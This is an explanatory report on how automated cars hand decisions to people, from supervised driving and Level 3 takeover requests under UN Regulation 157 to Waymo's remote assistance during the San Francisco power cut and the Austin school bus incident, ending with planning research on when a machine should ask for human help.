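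IIHS (2024) concluded that partial automation is "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". That is a fair reading of the studies, which found no sign of a benefit but also did not find that partial automation caused extra crashes. The evidence is limited, though, because the cars had been on the road for years and their systems were far less capable than Tesla's current software, which also drives in cities.

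The evidence for emergency braking on its own is much stronger. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that pools data from car manufacturers and NHTSA, found that emergency braking cut rear-end crashes with injuries by nearly 60 percent in models from 2021 to 2023. Unlike in Tempe, the person drives and the machine monitors, which it can do for hours without getting bored.

### Who answers for the crash

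US regulators have opened many investigations into supervised cars. NHTSA began nearly 50 special investigations of Tesla crashes between 2016 and June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). In October 2025 it opened a broader inquiry into 2.88 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, after reports of cars running red lights and changing lanes into oncoming traffic. Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a reprint of a Xinhua news agency story, counts 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Three more fatal crashes with Autopilot or Full Self-Driving reportedly switched on came to light in November 2026, but *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) notes that the public versions of the federal records are partly redacted.

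A driver-assistance system can be on during a crash without having caused it. In June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 drove into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. Early reports said that a driver-assistance system had been in use. A month later the NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode the automation. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) calls the system Full Self-Driving, while Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* calls it Autopilot.

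The Katy crash shows that the driver's command prevails in a supervised car, even when it is a terrible mistake. In Uber's car too, any touch of the brake, accelerator or steering wheel gave the operator control. This authority makes it easy to hold the driver responsible for everything. After Tempe, prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The criminal outcome fits Alexander and colleagues' warning about "one operator, one site of blame" well, but the NTSB found causes well beyond the operator.

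At least one civil jury has divided responsibility differently. In Florida in 2019, a Tesla driver using Autopilot bent down to look for his phone, and the car ran through a junction and killed a young woman. Tesla argued that he had overridden the system by keeping his foot on the accelerator, but in August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned a third of the responsibility to Tesla and ordered it to pay about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal.

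Mukherjee and colleagues argue that drivers carry legal and moral responsibility for systems that they have neither the information nor the training to supervise properly. They cite a proposal by the legal scholars Rachum-Twaig and Perl to make the driver of a semi-autonomous car a legal "supervisor", whose liability would depend on whether the car supplied adequate alerts and information about its own state. Under this rule, watching a television programme would still have counted against the Tempe operator, but Uber would have had to explain why its car detected an object 5.6 seconds before the impact and did not alert her for the next 5.4 seconds.

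## Cars that hand control back: conditional automation and the takeover request

A Level 3 car does not require the driver to watch the road while the automation is on, which was the duty the Tempe operator neglected. The car must detect when it is approaching the limit of what it can handle and then issue a takeover request, a signal for the driver to resume control. The design is still conventional, but the driver is now allowed to leave the loop, sometimes for a long stretch, and has only seconds to overcome the out-of-the-loop problem when taking over.

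The best-known example is Drive Pilot from Mercedes-Benz. German authorities approved it in December 2021, and from 2022 owners of the S-Class saloon could use it in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. A later version raised the limit to 95 km/h. Drive Pilot's approval is based on the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers "automated lane keeping systems". A United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to the regulation. Its first version took effect in January 2021 and capped speed at 60 km/h. A 2022 amendment, which GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) summarises, raised the cap to 130 km/h. However, a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself while making an emergency stop for an unresponsive driver.

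### When the driver may look away

The regulation allows these systems only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing directions of traffic. The driver must switch the system on deliberately, with the seat belt fastened. The car must pass a self-check, and a recorder that logs when control passes between car and driver must be working.

From then on the car does all the driving, including in emergencies. It must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle at any speed it operates at. Ford's hands-free system left that case to the driver.

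The driver must still be available to take over, which is compatible with reading but not with napping. The car must detect at least two separate signs of availability within the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or a touch on the controls. Otherwise it gives a warning, and if the warning goes on for 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request. Unbuckling the belt or leaving the seat for more than a second also triggers a request.

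### A takeover, step by step

Some triggers are predictable from a map, such as the exit where the driver wants to leave the motorway. Others arise during the drive, and the regulation lists roadworks, bad weather, approaching emergency vehicles, missing lane markings and a load falling from a lorry. A system fault also triggers a request. For a planned event, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver never responds. For an unplanned one, it must come as soon as the car detects the problem.

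The request combines a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both. Films and games on the car's built-in screens stop immediately. Within four seconds the signal has to intensify and include something the driver can feel. Meanwhile the car keeps driving and may slow down, but it should not stop unless the traffic requires it.

When the car requests a takeover, the driver has to notice the signal, work out what it means, choose a response, move hands and feet back to the controls, and act. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which moving the arms back to the wheel took longer than perceiving and understanding the signal.

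Drivers take longer to regain awareness of the traffic than to look back at the road. The British Department for Transport's study *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge* distinguishes between perceiving what is around the car, understanding it, and predicting what will happen next. A driver who looks up and sees brake lights still needs to know whether the next lane is free and whether anyone is about to move into it. The study cites earlier research with response times of 3 to 20 seconds. Martens and van den Beukel (2013), in *The road to automated driving*, write that the driver must also recall the route ahead and learn what state the car is in.

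Researchers usually consider that the driver has taken over once they turn the wheel by more than 2 degrees or press the brake pedal more than 10 percent of the way. Under the regulation, if a driver responds just by taking hold of the wheel, the automation switches off only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example because they are looking at the road or the mirrors. A driver who is holding the wheel can also end the automation by steering, braking or accelerating.

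According to the regulation's introduction, the driver of a Level 3 car can override the system at any time. But a later clause allows the car to weaken or ignore steering or accelerator input that would itself cause an imminent collision.

If nobody responds, the car waits at least ten seconds after the request before beginning a fallback stop, called a "minimum risk manoeuvre", though it may begin at once after a severe failure. It turns on the hazard lights and brakes fairly gently, aiming for no more than 4 metres per second squared. It should stop in the safest place it can reach, which may be the hard shoulder or, failing that, its own lane. The driver can still take over during the stop. Afterwards, the automation stays off until the driver restarts the engine.

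### Seconds into metres

At 130 km/h a car covers 36 metres every second. The table applies the regulation's time limits to a car that holds that speed until the fallback stop begins, then brakes at 4 metres per second squared.

| Seconds after the request | What happens | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Visual signal with sound or vibration; built-in screens stop | 0 m |
| 4 | Latest moment for the stronger warning | 144 m |
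| 10 | Earliest moment for the fallback stop to begin | 361 m |
| 19 | Car stationary | 524 m |

The car therefore has to identify a motorway exit more than half a kilometre ahead. At 60 km/h the same sequence covers about 200 metres, which is one reason conditional automation is easier to introduce in traffic jams first.

Sensors often cannot provide the half kilometre of notice that a map can. If a car travelling at 130 km/h detects a stationary lorry 200 metres ahead, it would reach the lorry in five and a half seconds, which is too soon to give the driver ten seconds to take over. Braking at 5 metres per second squared would stop the car in about 130 metres, so the car has to brake by itself and involve the driver later.

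In 2013, Martens and van den Beukel warned about systems that hand back control because they cannot brake hard enough. They argued that a driver who has been out of the loop would very probably fail to take over safely in that situation. Regulation 157 largely reflects this view. It assigns sudden emergencies to the car and relies on the driver when conditions change more slowly. This makes the driver less risky to rely on but the car more expensive to build, since it must be able to cope alone before it may request a takeover.

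### How long people take

Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies, with 4,556 participants and 520 average takeover times from different experimental conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. The standard deviation does not include the variation among individual drivers within each experiment.

Holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds to takeover time on average. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they took over. Since most experiments tested each person repeatedly, many probably underestimate how long a first-time user would take. Drivers responded about 1.4 seconds more slowly to requests with only a visual signal than to requests with sound or vibration, although few studies made that comparison. Comparisons of younger and older drivers showed no clear effect of age.

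Drivers also take longer to resume control when they are given more notice. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, lists an experiment at 60 km/h in which the mean takeover time was 2.07 seconds with 3 seconds' notice and 3.47 seconds with 11. The highest average in Zhang and colleagues' data, almost 20 seconds, came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. Those drivers probably could have responded sooner but saw no need to. Takeover time therefore depends on drivers' motivation as well as their ability.

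The best-known study of unhurried takeovers is Eriksson and Stanton's *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (2017). According to Claims Journal (2017), 26 people aged 20 to 52 drove a simulator at 70 mph in normal motorway traffic, sometimes while doing a distracting task, and received takeover requests at intervals of 30 to 45 seconds. They needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control, according to the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). At 70 mph, a car travels about 800 metres in the longest of those times. The distracting task made responses slower and more variable.

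The slowest times in this experiment probably overstate what people need in an emergency, because nothing dangerous was happening and drivers had no reason to hurry. But the results may understate the time needed after a longer break, because these drivers were never away from driving for more than a minute or so, whereas the owner of a Level 3 car might have spent half an hour watching a film.

Eriksson and Stanton's main advice was to design for the range of drivers rather than the average. Suppose every driver of car A takes over in 4 seconds, while 99 in 100 drivers of car B take 2 seconds and the last takes 20. Car B has the better average, at 2.2 seconds, but with ten seconds' notice one of its drivers in 100 takes over too late. If a fleet of car B makes 100,000 takeovers a day, a thousand cars a day will begin to stop on the motorway. This fallback stop keeps them from driving on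 with nobody in control, but a stationary car in a motorway lane is the same hazard that the two Fords hit in San Antonio and Philadelphia.

Takeover times are skewed, with a long tail of slow responses. Zhang and colleagues say that their averages cannot establish how much notice is safe, because crashes come from extreme cases such as a driver who has fallen asleep. The averages also leave out people who never responded. Nearly all the studies used simulators, where a crash has no consequences. Liang and colleagues cite records of 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, with averages of only 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. But these were test drivers watching the road, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly an owner reading the news would respond.

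### How much notice to give

Seven seconds is a common allowance in experiments, and Liang and colleagues cite studies that found it too short for many drivers. They propose treating the notice as a sum:

notice = predicted takeover time + buffer.

The buffer is the time left to steady the car or avoid a hazard ahead after the driver begins to act. Across the experiments where both figures could be calculated, the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the average buffer was 6 seconds, so most of the warning time remained when the driver began to act.

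The regulation's ten seconds is a little more than that total, so it looks reasonable for a typical driver but short for a slow one. But a driver who gets a request well before any visible reason for it may treat it as a false alarm, and a request that comes too early gives up road the car could have driven. Liang and colleagues conclude that outcomes improve with more notice up to a point and then worsen. They suggest that the car should predict each driver's takeover time from the traffic and from sensor data on the driver's posture and gaze. This is sensible, but unusual drivers are the hardest to predict, and the fixed minimum would still have to protect them.

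A car that let its driver sleep would need to allow much more time for a takeover. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* simulated such a car. The car raised the reclined seat, told the driver aloud to take over, and stopped after 30 seconds if the driver had not done so. At 130 km/h, a car travels more than a kilometre in that time.

### Quick responses and good ones

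A short takeover time can be a bad sign. Zhang and colleagues point out that under heavy mental workload or with little notice, some drivers respond fast and then brake or swerve too hard. IOTA's *DfT concern over 10 second rule for all lane keeping systems* reports that in the British study, people using their phones took back control sooner than others, but often kept using the phone while driving. The researchers thought these drivers might not have fully understood what the road required of them.

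This seems to contradict the finding that a handheld device slows people down. The difference may come from what drivers did with the phone. Someone who puts it away first will be slow, while someone who keeps hold of it will be fast but distracted. Either way, the regulation leaves a gap, because it stops the film on the car's own screen but has no such control over a phone in the driver's hand.

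Better measures include how close the car comes to a collision after the takeover and how sharply the driver brakes. A driver may do well on the first and badly on the second by braking abruptly to keep a large safety margin. Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza found in *It's about time!* that earlier requests led to safer responses to conflicts on the road. This supports giving notice before the hazard arrives, which matters more than shortening the response by tenths of a second.

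### What is on sale in 2026

Level 3 has done poorly commercially in recent years. The press reported in January 2026 that Mercedes was dropping Drive Pilot from its updated S-Class because few customers wanted it and it was expensive to build. In the United States, Mercedes had offered it only in California and Nevada, at up to 40 mph. BMW launched a rival system for its 7 Series in Germany in 2024, limited to 60 km/h. Stellantis, the owner of Peugeot and Jeep, announced a system in early 2025 but had shelved it by August, reportedly over cost, technical difficulties and doubts about demand. General Motors still plans a system that lets drivers look away from the road, starting with a Cadillac in 2028.

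Mercedes is now promoting supervised driving instead. Ashby (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US*, reports that the company's new motorway system will work at up to 130 km/h and reach German customers at the end of 2026. Drivers may let go of the wheel but must always be ready to take over. A companion system, due in the first half of 2027, will also handle city streets. The US motorway version will work at up to 85 mph, and DeMattia confirms in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* that it is Level 2. Bierenkoven's *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere* reports that selected owners in California will get early access in December 2026 and the rest of the country will follow in spring 2027.

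The supervised system may well be the more useful product for a customer, even though the driver has to watch the road. Drive Pilot allowed the driver to read, but only on certain roads, in suitable weather and at modest speeds. The supervised system works in far more places because its maker relies on the driver's supervision and does not have to prove that the car can recognise all its own limits. Supervision also compensates for a smaller set of sensors, which Ashby lists as cameras, radar and ultrasonic units, without the laser scanner that Drive Pilot used.

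China is moving the other way, though slowly. In December 2025 its government conditionally approved the country's first two Level 3 models, a Changan limited to 50 km/h in Chongqing and an Arcfox limited to 80 km/h in Beijing. 王 (2026) reports in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* that a mandatory national standard is now going through approval. The standard sets safety baselines for different levels of automation and strengthens training and information for users, to discourage misuse and excessive trust.

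### How the law moves the boundary

Regulation 157 specifies what the car must be able to do, but each country sets its own rules for what drivers may do. Reading behind the wheel might therefore be lawful in one country and negligent in another, even in the same car on the same kind of road.

The UK Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024, but the Act's main scheme is not yet in force. It creates the legal role of "user-in-charge" for a person who is in a position to control the car but is not controlling it because an authorised self-driving feature is on. Prosecutors cannot charge this person over how the car drives, for instance if it speeds or runs a red light. The company that obtained the authorisation is responsible for that. The user-in-charge is still responsible for matters such as insurance and must remain fit to take over.

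The protection ends when the notice period of a takeover request runs out, whether or not the person has taken the wheel. With a ten-second period, someone still putting down a book after eleven seconds would again have a driver's legal duties, even though the car would still be steering. The rule gives people a strong reason to respond, but its fairness depends on how long the slowest people need to take over. It would be unfair if courts treated every late response as the user's fault without asking whether the notice was long enough.

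On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulation for automated driving systems in general, and The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027 as its starting date. China, the European Union, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan developed it together, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The United States took part even though it does not apply Regulation 157. Countries still have to write the new rules into their own law.

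Regulation 157 specifies one feature in detail, including the second at which a warning must grow stronger. The general regulation relies more on evidence from the manufacturer. Manufacturers must run audited safety processes throughout a vehicle's life, carry out credible tests and show that the system poses no unreasonable risk, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). They must also record data and report how the vehicles perform in use. These reports could eventually show how often real owners miss a takeover request, which simulators cannot. The rules also cover vehicles with no driver on board, where a request for help must go to someone outside the car.

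## Robotaxis that ask remote staff: Waymo's remote assistance

A Waymo robotaxi has no driver on board to answer a takeover request. When the software cannot interpret a situation with confidence, it sends a question over the mobile network to a remote assistance agent in Arizona, Michigan or the Philippines. The agent usually answers within seconds, and the software goes on driving. This is still a conventional design, but the person is outside the vehicle and helps many vehicles in turn.

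Waymo belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. Stumpf (2026) reports in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* that it provides about half a million paid rides a week in 15 cities. Much of the public evidence about its remote agents comes from an inquiry by US senator Edward Markey, who sent seven companies 14 questions about their remote staff in February 2026. Waymo, Tesla, Zoox, Motional, May Mobility, Nuro and Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, all replied by letter.

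### From question to answer

According to Waymo's letter, the software contacts an agent when a situation is ambiguous and more context might help, even if it could proceed confidently without an answer. The request may be about whether a school bus has its stop signals on, or how to get around an obstacle. Other requests are for housekeeping, such as checking whether a passenger has left the car or made a mess in it. Each request goes to an available agent who has passed a test for that type of task.

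Waymo said in 2024 that its agents see live pictures from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional view of what its sensors have detected. Staff at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, also see what the software intends to do next. Motional's staff see only the outside of the car and cannot access the cabin's cameras or microphones.

In the simplest case, the agent confirms a fact, often with a yes or no. The agent can also tell the car that a lane is closed, or propose a path around an obstruction. At Motional, the car stops and sends the agent its own plan, which the agent approves or replaces, for instance with two lane changes to get past a crowded pick-up area.

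The software then decides what to do with the advice. In a video that Waymo cites, an agent proposes a path, but a cyclist is about to ride into that path, so the car waits until the road is clear before setting off. Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers, presumably because the obstacle moves or the car gets a better view.

A senior group in the United States, the Event Response Team, handles collisions, police and towing. After a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, an agent in Michigan called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

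Waymo's agents do not monitor cars between requests, so they avoid the vigilance problem of supervised driving. But they start every request without context and have to take in an unfamiliar street within seconds. A driver who had just followed a school bus for half a mile would already know what it was and that it had been stopping.

### Advice and remote driving

Connection delays are dangerous when a person drives a vehicle remotely. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving unsafe. At 25 mph, a car travels more than 3 metres in that time. Remote assistance tolerates delay better because the car keeps monitoring the road and can brake without waiting for the agent.

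The companies' letters and their later answers to Markey's staff give these figures:

| Company | Where remote staff work | One-way delay | Can staff drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (Philippines) | No, apart from a 2 mph tool for leaving a fast lane |
| Tesla | Austin, Palo Alto | Not given | Yes, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort |
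| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst | No |
| Motional | Las Vegas | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | No |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No |
| Aurora | Texas, Pittsburgh | Not given | No |

The spread in these delays probably matters less for remote assistance than Markey's office implies in its report, which treats the spread as a serious risk. An agent needs seconds to look at the scene and respond, so an extra tenth of a second in the network adds little. The office acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous.

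Waymo's 2 mph tool brings remote staff close to driving. If a car has stopped in a lane of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to creep forward at a fixed steering angle until it is on the shoulder. Waymo told Markey that nobody had used the tool outside training.

Tesla gives its remote staff more control. They can nudge a car forwards or backwards, reboot its systems or change its destination. If all of that fails, they can drive it themselves, starting from a standstill. The 10 mph limit makes delay less dangerous, since a car at that speed travels only about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, but a person watching through a camera can still misjudge the surroundings. By July 2026 Tesla had reported to NHTSA a crash classed as a remote operator collision, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*.

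### How many people for how many cars

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any moment and a fleet of just over 3,000 cars, or roughly one agent for every 43 cars. About half of the agents were in the Philippines. The 70 agents include the Event Response Team, according to Waymo's public summary of the letter.

Keeping seventy agents on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo was providing about 400,000 rides a week at the time, so each ride used an average of less than two minutes of an agent's paid time, including time spent waiting for requests. A taxi driver works for the whole ride and the empty trip to the next passenger.

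Waymo and the other six companies would not tell Markey how often their cars ask for help. Waymo called the number a trade secret and argued that a raw count would mislead because so many requests need no answer. It did say that requests per mile had fallen materially. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6 percent by 2026. This shows that its cars got better at handling these obstacles relative to other tasks, but not whether the total number of remote interactions fell.

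The best-known figures on how often robotaxis need remote help come from Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The next month, the New York Times reported that Cruise employed 1.5 operations workers per car and that staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, replied that the mileage figure counted every remote assistance session a car opened, including many that the car resolved before anyone looked. He said that cars received remote help for 2 to 4 percent of their driving time, and that the worker count included people with other jobs, such as cleaning and charging. Cruise told CNBC that it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars and that a car opened a session every 4 to 5 miles.

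Vogt's figures are consistent with each other. One agent for every 15 to 20 cars can attend to each car for at most 5 to 7 percent of the time, so cars that needed help 2 to 4 percent of the time would keep the agents fairly busy but leave them some spare time. He said that Cruise kept more agents than it needed on average to handle local bursts of requests, and he expected a larger fleet to need fewer agents per car.

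Waymo's cars may well request help far less often than Cruise's did, but this can't be established from the published figures, including Waymo's lower staffing. Waymo's cars drove about 4 million miles a week in early 2026. If they had opened a session every four to five miles, as Cruise's did, Waymo's agents would have had 42 to 53 seconds for each one on average, and most sessions apparently need no agent time.

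Even less information is available about Tesla, whose robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car's passenger seat. In its letter to Markey, Tesla named its two remote centres and described shifts with 7.5 hours of active work, but did not say how many staff it has, so outsiders cannot calculate how many cars each person supports.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

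Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes it also sends an agent a request to confirm that going ahead is safe, and the car waits at the junction for the answer. This worked for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., around sunset, requests rose well above their usual volume, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

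Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published within days, confirms a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests and a backlog that contributed to congestion. It also reports that Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

Waymo reported in its filing 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the area. In more than 96 percent of them, the car ended up driving on by itself, and in the rest, people had to fetch it. Some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as a traffic jam, so the total overstates the effect of the backlog. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) mentions more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its summary of a March 2026 city hearing, but it seems to have confused stops with cars, since only 829 cars were in the area.

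A small number of stuck cars did serious harm. SFCTA reports that one delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and that others obstructed firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. The surge also slowed Waymo's hotline for emergency services, so police and firefighters who needed a car moved were competing with the cars' requests for staff attention.

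Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. An agent who answers the second car in a line can't get it moving until someone frees the first. If remote assistance handles each car as a separate case, agents have no good way to tell which car is blocking the rest.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and that this was an "operational management failure". But the software contained the rule that made the cars ask and wait, so the distinction is not clear-cut. Waymo had adopted that rule out of caution when its fleet was small, and it had worked during smaller power cuts.

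Waymo has since made two main changes. A sudden rise in questions about dark signals now triggers an internal alert so managers can respond sooner. Staff can also mark part of a city as blacked out, which gives the cars enough context to cross dark junctions with fewer questions. Both changes are sensible but specific to power cuts. At the March hearing, Waymo would not say how many agents it has per car or when it would have more capacity to respond.

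### Why a queue forms so quickly

An invented example shows how cheap help becomes scarce. A company has 1,000 cars and 15 agents on duty. In a normal hour the cars send 600 requests that need an answer, and each takes an agent one minute. The number of agents needed is

agents = requests per hour × minutes per request ÷ 60,

which comes to 10. The 15 agents are busy two thirds of the time, and most cars get an answer almost at once. Then the power fails and requests triple.

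| | Normal hour | Surge |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per hour | 600 | 1,800 |
| Minutes per request | 1 | 1 |
| Agents needed | 10 | 30 |
| Agents on duty | 15 | 15 |
| Requests waiting after 10 minutes | Few or none | 150 |
| Wait for a car that asks at that point | Seconds | 10 minutes |

During the surge, 30 requests arrive every minute and the agents answer 15, so the queue grows by 15 a minute. It cannot grow forever, because waiting cars send no new requests. But by then the waiting cars are stopped at junctions and holding up traffic, which creates more situations where other cars need help.

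Vogt was right that larger fleets need proportionally fewer spare agents, as long as the cars request help for unrelated reasons. Random hourly variation in such requests is roughly the square root of their number, which is about 24 (4 percent) for 600 requests an hour and about 77 (1.3 percent) for 6,000. A power cut gives all the cars the same reason to request help, so a fleet ten times the size has a surge ten times the size, and pooling the agents does not reduce the proportion of spare agents needed.

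The company could keep 30 agents on duty constantly, but this would double its wage bill for an event that may happen once a year. The agents would also be idle for two thirds of a normal hour. Reducing the number of questions costs less. The surge adds 1,200 requests an hour and the agents can handle only 300 more, so the software would have to drop more than three quarters of the extra questions to prevent a lasting queue. Each dropped question also means one fewer human check. Software that weighs up whether to ask would have to count a long queue as a reason not to.

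The backlog probably had several causes. If all 829 cars had sent one 30-second question at once, 70 agents could have answered them in about six minutes, but the trouble lasted most of an hour before Waymo suspended the service. Cars may have asked again at each new junction or needed longer help once they were stuck, and the agents were also serving other cities. Only agents certified for a task can take it on, which would have further reduced the number available.

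Waymo's growth will make such surges larger. The company had 4,000 cars in October 2026 and wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). At February's ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 470 agents on duty. Waymo expects to need fewer agents per car as the software improves, which would save money in normal hours but leave fewer agents available during a surge.

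### A wrong answer in Austin

Remote staff can also respond quickly but give the wrong answer. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law requires traffic in both directions to stop on a road like this one. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

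NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, reports that the car then sent an agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo moved.

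Markey's office asks whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or saw an outdated picture because of a slow connection. Neither seems likely. The agent was in Michigan, and Waymo requires its agents to be licensed. The bus was stopped with its signals on, so a picture a fraction of a second old would have shown the same thing. The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent gave that answer.

All seven companies had assured Markey that their software would not act on dangerous advice. That assurance is strongest when staff propose a path, because the software can check the path against its sensor data and refuse to drive into a cyclist. It is much weaker when staff answer a factual question. The software requested help with the bus because it had low confidence in its own reading, so it had little basis for rejecting the reply. The car could still have avoided hitting a child its sensors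 detected, but the sensors could not establish that passing was illegal.

If an agent wrongly says that a school bus's signals are on, the car loses a minute or so, but if the agent wrongly says they are off, a child crossing the road may die. The company could therefore require a second agent to agree before a car passes a school bus. That would double the work for those requests, which are presumably a small part of the total.

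Waymo had already had trouble with school buses for a different reason. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars running an August 2025 software release stopped for a bus but then drove on because the software classified them as blocking it. Waymo finished installing a fix in 3,067 vehicles on 17 November, before the agent's mistake in Austin. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it knows of happened after the fix was installed. NHTSA has not yet established how many of those incidents involved an agent's answer.

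### Whether the people have only moved

Critics say that driverless cars still depend on people, who now work where passengers can't see them. Markey wants the companies to be honest about their "reliance on human help". His letter opening the inquiry cites a former Waymo operator who reportedly said in 2021 that he had to intervene about 30 times a day. Waymo had reported 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles of testing in 2020. The two numbers probably measure different things, because California's disengagement reports count failures and takeovers during tests, not every question a car sends.

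Waymo replies that its software always does all of the driving. Agents supply information, and the software decides whether to use it.

The evidence supports Waymo on the driving itself. One person cannot drive 43 cars, and agents who take seconds to answer cannot be preventing collisions. Most of a taxi driver's work is no longer done by a person. But Waymo's reply does not address whether the car can finish its journey without help. In its letter to Markey, Waymo stressed that the software usually resolves its own queries. In its filing on the power cut, it acknowledged that a car with a query about a dark traffic signal waits until an agent has dealt with it. The car keeps full control of its steering and brakes during that wait but cannot continue its journey.

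The Austin case raises a similar problem about authority. The software formally had final authority, since it could have kept the car where it was, but in practice the agent's "No" determined what the car did.

It would be useful to know how often a car has to wait for an answer before it can move, how long it waits, and how often the answer is wrong, but no US rule requires companies to publish these numbers. They would be more useful than a count of all requests, which would do little to resolve the argument, for the reason Waymo gives. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that George Mason University engineer Missy Cummings argued after the power cut that regulators should control how robotaxi companies use remote staff. Markey has called on NHTSA to investigate and is drafting legislation.

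## When a vehicle should ask: planning models that put a price on human help

When a robotaxi asks for help at a traffic light that has gone out, it takes up a human agent's time and blocks the junction while it waits. But if it never asks, it will sometimes make a mistake that a person would have prevented. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI concerned with choosing sequences of actions, model this decision by giving the burden of human help a numerical value and comparing it with the harm the help is likely to prevent.

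Much of this research builds on the work of Shlomo Zilberstein, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. In *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*, Zilberstein (2015) points out that many supposedly autonomous machines are semi-autonomous. A Roomba vacuum, for example, can get stuck in a tight corner and cannot climb stairs. A person may judge the situation better than the machine, do something it cannot, or do the same thing more skilfully.

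### Plans that include the person

Most such machines plan without considering what people might do. The Mars rover Curiosity, for example, enters a "safe mode" when it detects certain irregularities and waits for engineers on Earth to send a new plan, but its own planning doesn't account for the engineers' actions. Zilberstein calls this kind of system type I. A type II system also treats the person as outside the machine, but it has a model of possible human actions and uses it in planning. A vacuum cleaner of this type could text its owner to ask to be carried upstairs.

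In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Cooperative Control and Adjustable Autonomy*, Mouaddib, Zilberstein and colleagues had already computed plans for when a robot should request a supervisor's attention or hand over control. Zilberstein's 2015 paper adds a safety requirement. A machine is in a live state if it can still reach its goal, with human help if necessary. Otherwise it is at a dead end, like a rover with a flat battery that it can no longer charge.

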